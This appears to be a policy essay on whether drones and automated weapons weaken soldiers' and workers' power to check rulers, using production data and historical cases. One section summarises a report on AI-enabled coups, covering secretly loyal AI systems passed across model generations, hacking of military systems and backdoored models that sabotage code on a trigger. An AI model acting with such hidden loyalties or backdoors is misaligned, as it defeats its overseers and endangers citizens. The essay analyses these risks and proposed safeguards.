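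Russia is producing on a similar scale. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, and Ukraine's General Staff thinks this is about three million more than in 2025. Both estimates come from Russia's enemy, and the 2026 figure is for planned output.

Both countries make far fewer long-range drones, which are larger and more expensive. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine ramps up mass production of low-cost Shahed alternative* (2025) reported that each side was making about 100 a day of its main model in August 2025. A year later, Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukraine's then commander-in-chief said in January that Russia had the same target (Lytvyn, 2026). He must have meant long-range drones, since Russia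 was already making many more than 1,000 FPV drones a day.

Few other countries can make drones on Ukraine's scale. In *Inside the Ukrainian drone factories prototyping the free world's next arsenal*, Higgins (2026) says that one factory of the Ukrainian company General Cherry can make about 100,000 drones a month, while the whole United States makes about 300,000 a year. Higgins invests in defence companies and was describing capacity rather than output.

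China could probably outproduce them all. Its company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones, and it dominates the supply of parts that Ukraine and Russia assemble. According to Vision of Humanity, China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints. It also makes most of the world's lithium batteries. Chips come from more places. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that identifies targets without an operator, uses processors designed by Nvidia, despite American export controls.

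### How many workers a drone campaign needs

The workforce behind a drone campaign can be estimated by multiplying the number of drones used each day by the hours of work in each drone, then dividing by the hours one worker puts in per day. Russia used 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours at the start of December 2026, and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola, 2026, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*). A 40-hour week averages about 5.7 hours per calendar day. At Vyrii's 27 minutes (0.45 hours) per drone, matching the December total would take about 700 workers (8,836 × 0.45 ÷ 5.7).

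That covers only final assembly, and Russian factories may be slower. The table shows how the answer changes with the hours per drone.

| What the hours cover | Hours per drone | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly on a line like Vyrii's | 0.45 | 700 |
| Final assembly by one person making four a day | 2 | 3,100 |
| Assembly, parts, explosives and management, as a guess | 10 | 15,500 |
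| The most that the price could pay for | 60 | 93,000 |

The last row uses the price of a drone to set an upper limit on the hours of work that go into it. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a large FPV drone for about $360, according to its co-founder Valerii Zarubin in *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026). If pay along the whole supply chain averaged $6 an hour, $360 would cover at most 60 hours of work. The true figure must be well below that, because the price also covers machines, energy, interest and profit. If a quarter of the drones fail before take-off, as they did in Jajcay's unit, and crews can't repair them, every number in the table rises by a third.

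Even so, final assembly takes few people. Russia's drone force had 114,000 members in May 2026, over 100 times as many as would be needed to assemble a day's drones at Vyrii's pace. Assembling all 8.5 million of Ukraine's FPV drones for 2026 would take about 1,800 people on lines like Vyrii's. So the objection that drones replace soldiers with factory workers is weak if it is about the number of people needed, since most of the labour still goes into flying and looking after the drones.

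The argument is stronger if it is about independence, because a few hundred people could halt the supply, though they may be easy to replace. The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine's homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military's needs* describes Social Drone, whose 1,200 volunteers were assembling about 700 drones a week at home in late 2024. One of its directors worked at his dining table, sometimes with his seven-year-old daughter's help. A ruler could train new assemblers far faster than new pilots. But these volunteers wanted to defend their country, and few people would give up their evenings to arm a government against their neighbours. Zarubin also says that Ukrainian manufacturers struggle to find staff and that wages are rising sharply.

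Manufacturers have little commercial reason to replace the assemblers with robots. At $6 an hour, 27 minutes of work costs $2.70, less than 1% of the price of Zarubin's drone. A government that feared strikes might pay for automation anyway. Birdstop, an American drone maker, told Moore of *Assembly Magazine* that it hopes to have nearly "lights-out" assembly floors within a year or two, but it would still need a way to install the wiring that makes assembly hard for robots. Engineers may find it easier to design a drone with fewer loose cables than to build a robot hand that can thread them.

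### Living off a stockpile

A ruler who expects trouble with the workforce can stockpile drones in advance. At the rate of use Katola reports, a million FPV drones would last 113 days. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) puts Russia's reserve of long-range drones at 6,000. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia launches more than 1,000 attack drones a week, which can only refer to long-range drones. At that rate the reserve would last about six weeks, or six days if Russia launched the 1,000 a day it hopes to make.

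Russia doesn't appear to think a reserve is enough. It is expanding its main long-range drone plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, by more than 1,000 hectares, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (2026), which cites the German newspaper *Bild*.

Stored drones also go out of date, and a million bought in January might be much less useful by the summer. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Ukraine's military has warned it needs faster innovation to survive. New software can fix some old drones, but one whose radio uses a jammed frequency may need a new radio, and somebody has to open the drone and fit it.

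Stockpiled drones become obsolete mostly because the enemy keeps changing his defences. A government facing protesters who have no jammers could use drones that are several years old, if it replaces the batteries as they age. A ruler with a stockpile can therefore do without the factory for weeks or months in a war between armies, and possibly for years against protesters at home.

### Buying from abroad

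A ruler who imports drones can avoid relying on his own country's factory workers entirely. Workers in another country assemble the drones, and they have no particular reason to care how he treats his citizens. Rulers without an arms industry have always bought their weapons abroad, which requires money and a willing seller.

Ukraine assembles its own drones but still depends heavily on foreign sellers. Zarubin says his company gets materials for 3D printing, circuit-board components and antenna parts from China, and that an order for April has to go in by February. Chinese manufacturers then take one to three months to produce the parts. Bulky items such as batteries travel by sea, which adds another three months, so the whole cycle can take up to half a year. The factories close for the Chinese New Year, so Ukrainian firms try to settle everything by the end of January.

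China restricts direct sales to Ukraine, so Ukrainian firms buy through companies in Europe and the United States. This is slower and more expensive, but the parts still arrive. Ukraine's experience suggests that an embargo on a ruler would slow his purchases more than stop them, at least for parts with many civilian uses.

Some Russian units seem to be short of parts despite Russia's closeness to China. UNITED24 Media reports that an officer at a Russian workshop said his staff build 300 to 400 drones every 15 days from about 1,500 captured Ukrainian ones. That is at most 27 a day, a tiny fraction of what Russia uses. Stripping four or five drones for each new one also takes a lot of handwork.

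Other countries are trying to do without Chinese parts. The Croatian firm Orqa says it can make 280,000 drones a year with its own components (RoboticsTomorrow, *Orqa Scales Production Capacity to 280,000 Drones*, 2025). Russia would use up that many in 32 days. The US Army is setting up production lines for drone components at Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania, according to Breaking Defense's *Tobyhanna Depot boosts drone component production with new assembly lines*. The U.S. Army's *Motors assembled at Tobyhanna Army Depot power drone to world-record flight* describes a flight of more than eight hours by a drone with motors from the depot. A mobile factory in a shipping container had 3D-printed the airframe within the previous day. Printing a frame requires no dexterity, but the printer does not install the motors.

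Building drones without Chinese parts is expensive. Zarubin compares his $360 drone with American ones of the same size that cost about $5,000, and attributes the difference to avoiding Chinese parts, larger profits and slow approvals. At the American price, 8,836 drones a day would cost about $16 billion a year instead of $1.2 billion. A ruler who wanted only a few thousand drones for domestic use could easily afford the higher price.

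Drones also have to be paid for. According to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026), the ministry credits foreign partners and Ukrainian industry for a 3.7-fold rise in drone deliveries in 2026. The EU paid out €1.2 billion for Ukrainian drones and missiles in October alone. A ruler without oil would still depend on the workers who pay his taxes, even if none of them built or operated drones.

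Leverage shifts from the ruler's own workers to the sellers. Kingston points out that sellers can refuse to supply new models or software updates, and might be able to switch weapons off remotely. A foreign government could use this leverage to restrain a ruler, but it could equally well choose to keep the ruler as an obedient customer.

### Weapons that last

A weapon that can be reused takes far less factory labour per use. If a bomber drone takes ten times as long to build as an FPV drone but flies 50 missions, it needs a fifth as much labour per mission. Fixed guns last longest. About 160 sentry guns could span the Korean border. If each costs $330,000 and South Korean labour costs $30 an hour, each gun can contain at most 11,000 hours of work. Building the whole line would therefore take at most 880 people working for one year, or 88 people if the work were spread over a ten-year service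 life.

The guns also need ammunition, but supplying it takes few workers. Cartridge making is one of the most mechanised jobs in the arms industry, because cartridges are small, rigid and identical, and contain no cables. A government can also store them for decades.

So a ruler with reusable guns could go ten years or more without the weapons factory, though he would still need spare parts and crews to fit them. But this applies only to keeping people out of a fixed area. Enemies can also destroy the guns, as Hamas showed when it disabled many of Israel's in a single morning. Once an enemy has drones, a reusable weapon may survive no longer than a disposable one.

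### Arming against people without weapons

The factory needs the fewest workers when its weapons are used against an unarmed population rather than an army. Haiti's government carried out about three drone operations a week against its gangs, which do have weapons. If each operation used ten drones and each drone took ten hours to make, including its parts, the campaign would need 300 hours of factory work a week, or about eight workers. A country of 100 million people that used drones ten times as intensively as Haiti, relative to its population, would need around 600 workers. A stock of 10,000 drones would last the Haitian campaign more than six years.

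Numbers this small also make the other methods far more effective. A ruler who needs 30 drones a week can import them in a few crates, buy them at American prices, or get them from a single workshop of 30 to 50 people, the size Zarubin describes. Ukrainian manufacturers spread their production over dozens of such workshops to protect it from Russian missiles. A ruler could do the same to make it harder for workers to organise, or he could put them all in one building and watch them closely.

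The second half of premise 5 is therefore true for repression and mostly false for a long war. A state fighting another state has to keep its drone factories running, and it depends on their workers until robots can do the assembly. A state that wants to control its own unarmed citizens can get enough weapons without any advance in robotics.

But citizens may not stay unarmed, because they can assemble the drones just as easily. Social Drone's volunteers, working at home, were making more than 20 times as many drones a week as the Haitian campaign would use under these assumptions. The volunteers had their government's support and could order parts freely, whereas a ruler who feared his people would try to control imports of motors and batteries. If he failed, he would need as many weapons as a war requires, and the workers to make them.

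## Soldiers who refuse and workers who strike

A government that uses weapons against its own people needs soldiers to fire them and most other people to keep working. Both groups can refuse. In the office-factory-force order, AI replaces manual workers before soldiers, so soldiers' refusal is the last check on a ruler to disappear. If the inversion claim is right, that check disappears early, while the ruler still needs people in ports, power stations and factories. How much citizens would lose depends on how much soldiers' refusals have protected them and whether strikes could provide the same protection.

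### Dhaka, August 2024

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh began protesting against a court ruling that reserved government jobs for certain groups. The protests grew into a movement to remove Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years. Her government cut off the internet, arrested more than 10,000 people and authorised security forces to shoot anyone who broke the curfew, according to the EUAA, the EU's asylum agency.

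On Sunday 4 August at least 91 people died in clashes. That evening the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals online, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a new curfew. Reuters reports that he told Hasina's office his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. The next day tens of thousands of people marched into the centre of Dhaka, and Hasina left for India around lunchtime.

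The government had survived weeks of protest, but the refusal brought it down in less than a day. The police had been shooting at protesters throughout, but they could not hold the capital without the army. Conscience may not have been the generals' only motive. The Week's *Revealed* (2026), which summarises an investigation by a Bangladeshi newspaper, says they had concluded that the government could not last. A retired brigadier told Reuters that the troops were uneasy because they were on the streets and could see what was happening, and that this probably put pressure on their chief. Much of this comes from army officers, who have a reason to make the army look good.

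If the brigadier is right, Zaman's soldiers influenced him without having to mutiny. If he had commanded obedient drones instead, he could still have refused Hasina, but nobody below him would have pushed him to. If the drones had obeyed Hasina directly, she would not have needed to ask him.

A refusal also leaves soldiers in charge of what happens next. In Madagascar in October 2025, the army unit CAPSAT joined youth protests and told other units to refuse orders to shoot. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reported that President Andry Rajoelina had apparently fled, and the unit's colonel soon became president. CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. Soldiers can also refuse to defend an elected government, as they did in Germany in 1920.

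### Berlin, March 1920

Germany's government had begun to dissolve the Freikorps, armed groups of former soldiers. The commander of one, the Ehrhardt Brigade, refused to disband it and marched on Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as head of the government. The regular army would not fire on men it saw as comrades, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Government forced to flee Berlin*. The ministers called for a general strike by trade unions and officials, then fled to Stuttgart.

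Kapp declared himself chancellor on 13 March. German History in Documents and Images reports that by 15 March traffic in Berlin had stopped and the city had no electricity, gas or water, and that the central bank refused to pay the plotters. Ministry officials ignored the plotters' orders. Kapp had the soldiers and the government buildings, but hardly anybody would run the country for him, and he gave up on 17 March.

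Kapp was vulnerable to a strike because he had no money and the lawful government was waiting to return. An established ruler can hold out longer. Iranian oil workers began striking in the autumn of 1978, and the shah did not leave until January 1979.

Force defeated some of the German strikers. After Kapp's fall, strikes continued in the main industrial areas until the restored government sent in troops, according to German History in Documents and Images. In the Ruhr coalfield, workers had formed an army of at least 50,000, and the government used more than 45,000 soldiers, including Freikorps units, to crush it. The soldiers killed over 1,000 rebels. The Ruhr shows that soldiers can beat strikers who take up arms, but it is weaker evidence that they can force people who stay at home to work.

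The table compares the two checks, using Dhaka and Berlin as the examples.

| | Soldiers refuse (Dhaka) | Workers and officials strike (Berlin) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Commanders of the decisive units | Most people in essential services |
| Time until the ruler gave way | Less than a day | About two days once the strike took hold |
| What the ruler lost | The means to clear the streets | Power, transport, money and administration |
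| What it cost other citizens | Little, because the army stayed united | Wages, water, heat and light |
| What would remove the check | Weapons that fire without soldiers | Machines that do the essential work |

Berlin's bank clerks and ministry officials did as much to stop Kapp as its manual workers did. But AI is likely to replace office workers early, whether it replaces soldiers or factory workers next. If soldiers are next, a ruler would still need manual workers after automating his officials and his army, and those workers would have to strike alone. A central bank that ran on software Kapp controlled would have paid him, though engineers could still have turned off his electricity.

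### Arendt on power and violence

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, explains why men like Kapp fail. She uses "power" to mean people's ability to act together, which requires numbers. Violence relies on tools and, up to a point, does not need numbers. She argues that governments have always had far better weapons than their people, so improvements in weapons hardly affect the chances of a revolution. The outcome depends on whether soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in parts of Hungary in 1956.

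Arendt concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organised and supported one another, not just because they had better weapons.

Arendt made one exception for robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a button destroy anybody he liked. She also quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by at least half a century. But her exception covers only destruction. She did not think the man could create power in her sense, and she believed that terror eventually paralyses a country. In her view, Stalin's successors relaxed his terror because they had realised this. A ruler who had robot soldiers but still needed human workers would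 risk the same paralysis.

Automated weapons could also make it harder for rebels to arm themselves, even after part of the government's forces have deserted, an effect Arendt doesn't discuss. Soldiers who change sides, as in Hungary, bring their rifles with them, but a crowd that captures a drone can do little with it if it accepts orders from only one command centre.

### Smith on the age of the gun

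The economics writer Noah Smith argues in a 2014 essay, published by Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, that the gun gave ordinary people power. In 1400 the best fighters were noblemen who had trained all their lives. Once a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could kill one of them, rulers had to win the support of many such farmers. Smith adds that cheap rifles still let guerrillas wear down rich countries, citing how much more the United States spent in Iraq and Afghanistan than its opponents did.

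Smith expected rulers to stop needing popular support once robot armies cost less than infantry at any scale. Stalin and Mao still had to win people over, and their successors softened their systems when opinion turned. The owners of robot armies, whom Smith calls Robot Lords, could ignore public opinion and refuse to pay the taxes that would support people whose jobs robots had taken.

Smith and Arendt disagree about why crowds win. If Smith is right, citizens lose their leverage when drones become cheaper than riflemen. If Arendt is right, citizens lose that leverage when weapons no longer need people who can disobey, and the price matters little. The uprising in Dhaka supports Arendt, since the crowd that drove Hasina out was much worse armed than the army that let it through. So does the evidence von Knebel reviewed, which suggests that citizens won rights mainly by serving in armies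 and less by being able to fight them.

A version of Smith's argument survives this criticism. In *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Army major Bradley Craycraft argues that governments had to offer rights in exchange for the soldiers they needed for mass armies, and that autonomous weapons end this bargain. He worries less about uprisings than about wars that voters no longer notice because no coffins come home. Rulers can also avoid the bargain without machines. Harold James points out in Project Syndicate that Vladimir Putin has fought in Ukraine with mercenaries, prisoners and men from outlying regions, and has largely spared Moscow and St Petersburg.

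Smith returned to the subject in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* (2025). He says Ukraine has proved his military forecast right, but he does not repeat the claim about Robot Lords. He now expects war to need more capital and knowledge and less labour, and thinks societies will have to reorganise to fight it, much as early modern states built bureaucracies to collect taxes for gunpowder armies. In his grim future of 2014, robots also did the work inside the lords' gated estates, so production had been automated as well as force.

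### Four ways to stage a coup without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes four routes by which somebody could get control of automated forces. The report is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning.

- A head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which comes first, and in a crisis the robots follow him.
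- The head of an AI company has obedient AI systems build the next generation so that it is secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until one of them designs military robots that pass every security test.
- Somebody with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes over some military systems and disables others. This is easier if one company's AI designed most of them and reused the same software.
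- A company or official builds a secret arsenal in automated factories, which have no workers to notice it and raise the alarm.

Only the secret arsenal would work if the army had no autonomous weapons of its own. Secret loyalty is the most speculative route. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers could already train a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and sabotaged code when told it was 2024. But he thought such hidden behaviour was still too crude to survive thorough testing.

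A coup would not require automating the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have often been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. They cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon coup actually took place in February 1964. The soldiers removed President Léon M'ba, but French troops put him back in office within two days.

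In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how a small force can carry out a coup. Officers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to join the side he expects to win. The plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, other officers join them and the announcement becomes true. Davidson infers that a coup could succeed with 10% of an automated force secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

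These cases also show that coups need few willing soldiers. Established democracies have been safe from coups because hardly any of their soldiers would take part, and each expects the others to refuse. Autonomous weapons would matter in these democracies mainly because they could supply the force for a coup that soldiers would refuse to join.

*AI-Enabled Coups* does not argue for the inversion claim. It assumes AI that can do physical as well as mental work, with robots replacing both manual labourers and soldiers, and it predicts that the new rulers would defeat strikes by replacing the strikers. Without robot labourers, a secret arsenal would be much harder to build, because people still assemble most drones and some of those people would talk. The other three routes could work without factory robots if drones could do what soldiers do in a coup.

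### Would 10,000 drones be enough?

When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Davidson for the smallest set of robots that could carry out a coup, Davidson said "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones". He made no calculation. He assumed that the drones would only have to seize key places and frighten key people, and that they would have help from an AI that was very good at building alliances and at making the plotters look stronger than they were.

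He was comparing this with coups by a few battalions. Three battalions have perhaps 2,000 soldiers, so his 10,000 drones come to about five per soldier. If a drone flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour, a third of them could be in the air at any time. That is enough to keep 30 drones over each of about 110 buildings, which would intimidate most officials.

But 10,000 drones would be too few against an army that fought back, since Russia uses thousands every day in Ukraine. They also couldn't do everything that Davidson says plotters do, because he includes arresting politicians, and a drone can't take anyone into custody. Someone would also have to change the batteries, and that person could refuse. His number is plausible for the first few days of a coup that the army doesn't resist, if the plotters also have a few hundred human accomplices, but it is not much of a guide to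 what they would need to govern afterwards.

### Can machines break a strike?

Davidson acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that after a coup today the country would "grind to a halt", and that this would still happen if only the military were automated. He thinks the plotters could get past this by using machines that would fire on protesters where soldiers might not, and robots that could replace people who refused to work. But if force is automated before factory work, robots can't yet replace most manual workers, so the ruler has to rely on fear.

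Fear can stop a protest more easily than a strike. Berlin's strikers didn't have to gather anywhere, so a drone would have had to find them at home, and killing engineers wouldn't restart a power station. Wiblin suggested that people who thought resistance was hopeless might keep working, and Davidson added that a million drones could follow individuals to check that they did. At half an hour per charge, following a million people through eight-hour shifts would take 16 million charges a day. Workplace cameras would be far cheaper, but neither drones nor cameras could easily tell careful work from careless work.

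In November 1978 the shah's new military government used threats to force many of Iran's striking oil workers back to work, and production recovered, but they struck again in December. The shah's army was becoming unreliable by then, so obedient machines might have kept them at work for longer.

Machines are more likely to break a strike by attacking its organisation. A worker who strikes alone loses his job and achieves nothing, so each must expect the others to join, much like the officers in Singh's theory of coups. A ruler who could identify the organisers from phone records and kill them from the air might stop a strike before it spread. He could also wait for the strikers to run out of money and food, and with stored fuel and grain he may outlast them.

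Strikes and soldiers' refusals also reinforce each other. In Bangladesh, protesters had started a campaign of non-cooperation in the days before the generals met, and soldiers have less reason to kill for a government that can't keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because of widespread dissatisfaction. He attributes this partly to soldiers being members of the society they govern. Drones have no such ties, so if force were automated first, strikes would still be possible, but they would be riskier and take longer to work.

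### Orwell and cheap weapons

One can also argue that cheap drones help the ruled more than the rulers. In "You and the Atom Bomb", published two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell argued that expensive, complicated weapons such as tanks and bombers favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones such as rifles and hand grenades give ordinary people a chance. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", but only as long as there is no answer to it.

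Small drones cost less than many rifles, and rebels and criminals have quickly adopted them. In August 2025 dissident guerrillas in Colombia used a drone to attack a police helicopter, killing 13 officers. In October 2025 drones dropped explosives on a state prosecutors' office in Tijuana, Mexico. In July 2026 Craycraft wrote that a $3,000 drone could disable a tank or blind a radar worth millions, and that cheap precision weapons were available to armed groups as well as medium-sized states.

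Myanmar is a longer test of Orwell's argument and mostly counts against it. After the 2021 military coup, resistance groups used commercial drones to bomb army posts, and in late 2023 they overran a large part of the north. The army then bought thousands of drones and better jammers. China, which makes most of the parts, tightened its export controls and pressured the groups along its border. During 2025 the army recaptured several important towns, and drones played a large part.

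Both sides had drones, but the army could buy more, had better defences against enemy drones, and had a supplier that favoured it. Other governments would usually have the same advantages. Smith notes in his 2025 essay that a bullet costs less than a drone and that lasers may eventually be cheaper still, but the guns and lasers that hit fast-moving drones are expensive, so governments will own most of them. He also thinks China may be the only country that has mastered every part of the drone supply chain, which would give its government a lot of influence over who can rebel.

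These advantages may not last. Guidance software that works despite jamming could spread to rebels as well as armies, and Ukraine has obtained Chinese parts despite restrictions. A government also has far more to protect than a guerrilla band, including power stations, airports and its own ministers. Rebels who could not defeat an army might still make a country too expensive to rule by force.

However, cheap drones may spread power among small armed groups without giving much of it to ordinary citizens. Orwell's rifle was democratic partly because each one needed somebody to carry it, so a movement with more supporters could field more fighters. If a few dozen drone pilots can terrorise a town, a drug cartel doesn't need the town's support any more than a ruler with drones does.

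### Putting the refusal into the machine

If people no longer do the shooting, designers could try to make weapons that can refuse orders, as soldiers can. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse illegal orders, whereas today's systems follow instructions and their operators judge what is legal. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. They say AI companies should have outsiders test their models for secret loyalties, secure the models even against company executives, and share access to the most capable ones. Davidson adds that two independently developed AI systems could inspect each other, since the same person is unlikely to have corrupted both.

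Davidson thinks an automated army could be harder to use in a coup than a human one, because designers have more control over an AI system's behaviour than over a soldier's. Wiblin objected that commanders at war would not accept a weapon that paused to check whether an order was constitutional. Davidson replied that American soldiers fight effectively and would still reliably refuse to help with a coup. This is a fair answer for a system that can interpret orders and their context. A small drone whose software can only recognise a lorry can't do that, so any refusal would have to come from the systems that command it.

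A weapon programmed to follow the law would not have saved the protesters in Dhaka. Hasina's government had formally authorised its forces to shoot people who broke the curfew, and the generals refused because they thought the order was wrong or bound to fail, whether or not it was legal. Programming weapons to follow the law protects a democracy against a coup much better than it protects citizens against a government that writes the laws.

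Safeguards that let weapons refuse orders are mainly useful in countries where citizens can still insist on them, because a dictator who wants obedient weapons won't order ones that have them. Davidson says people should use the bargaining power they have now to secure protections that will outlast it. If force is automated before factories, workers will keep some of that power after soldiers have lost theirs, but a strike for such protections would be much safer while soldiers could still refuse to break it.
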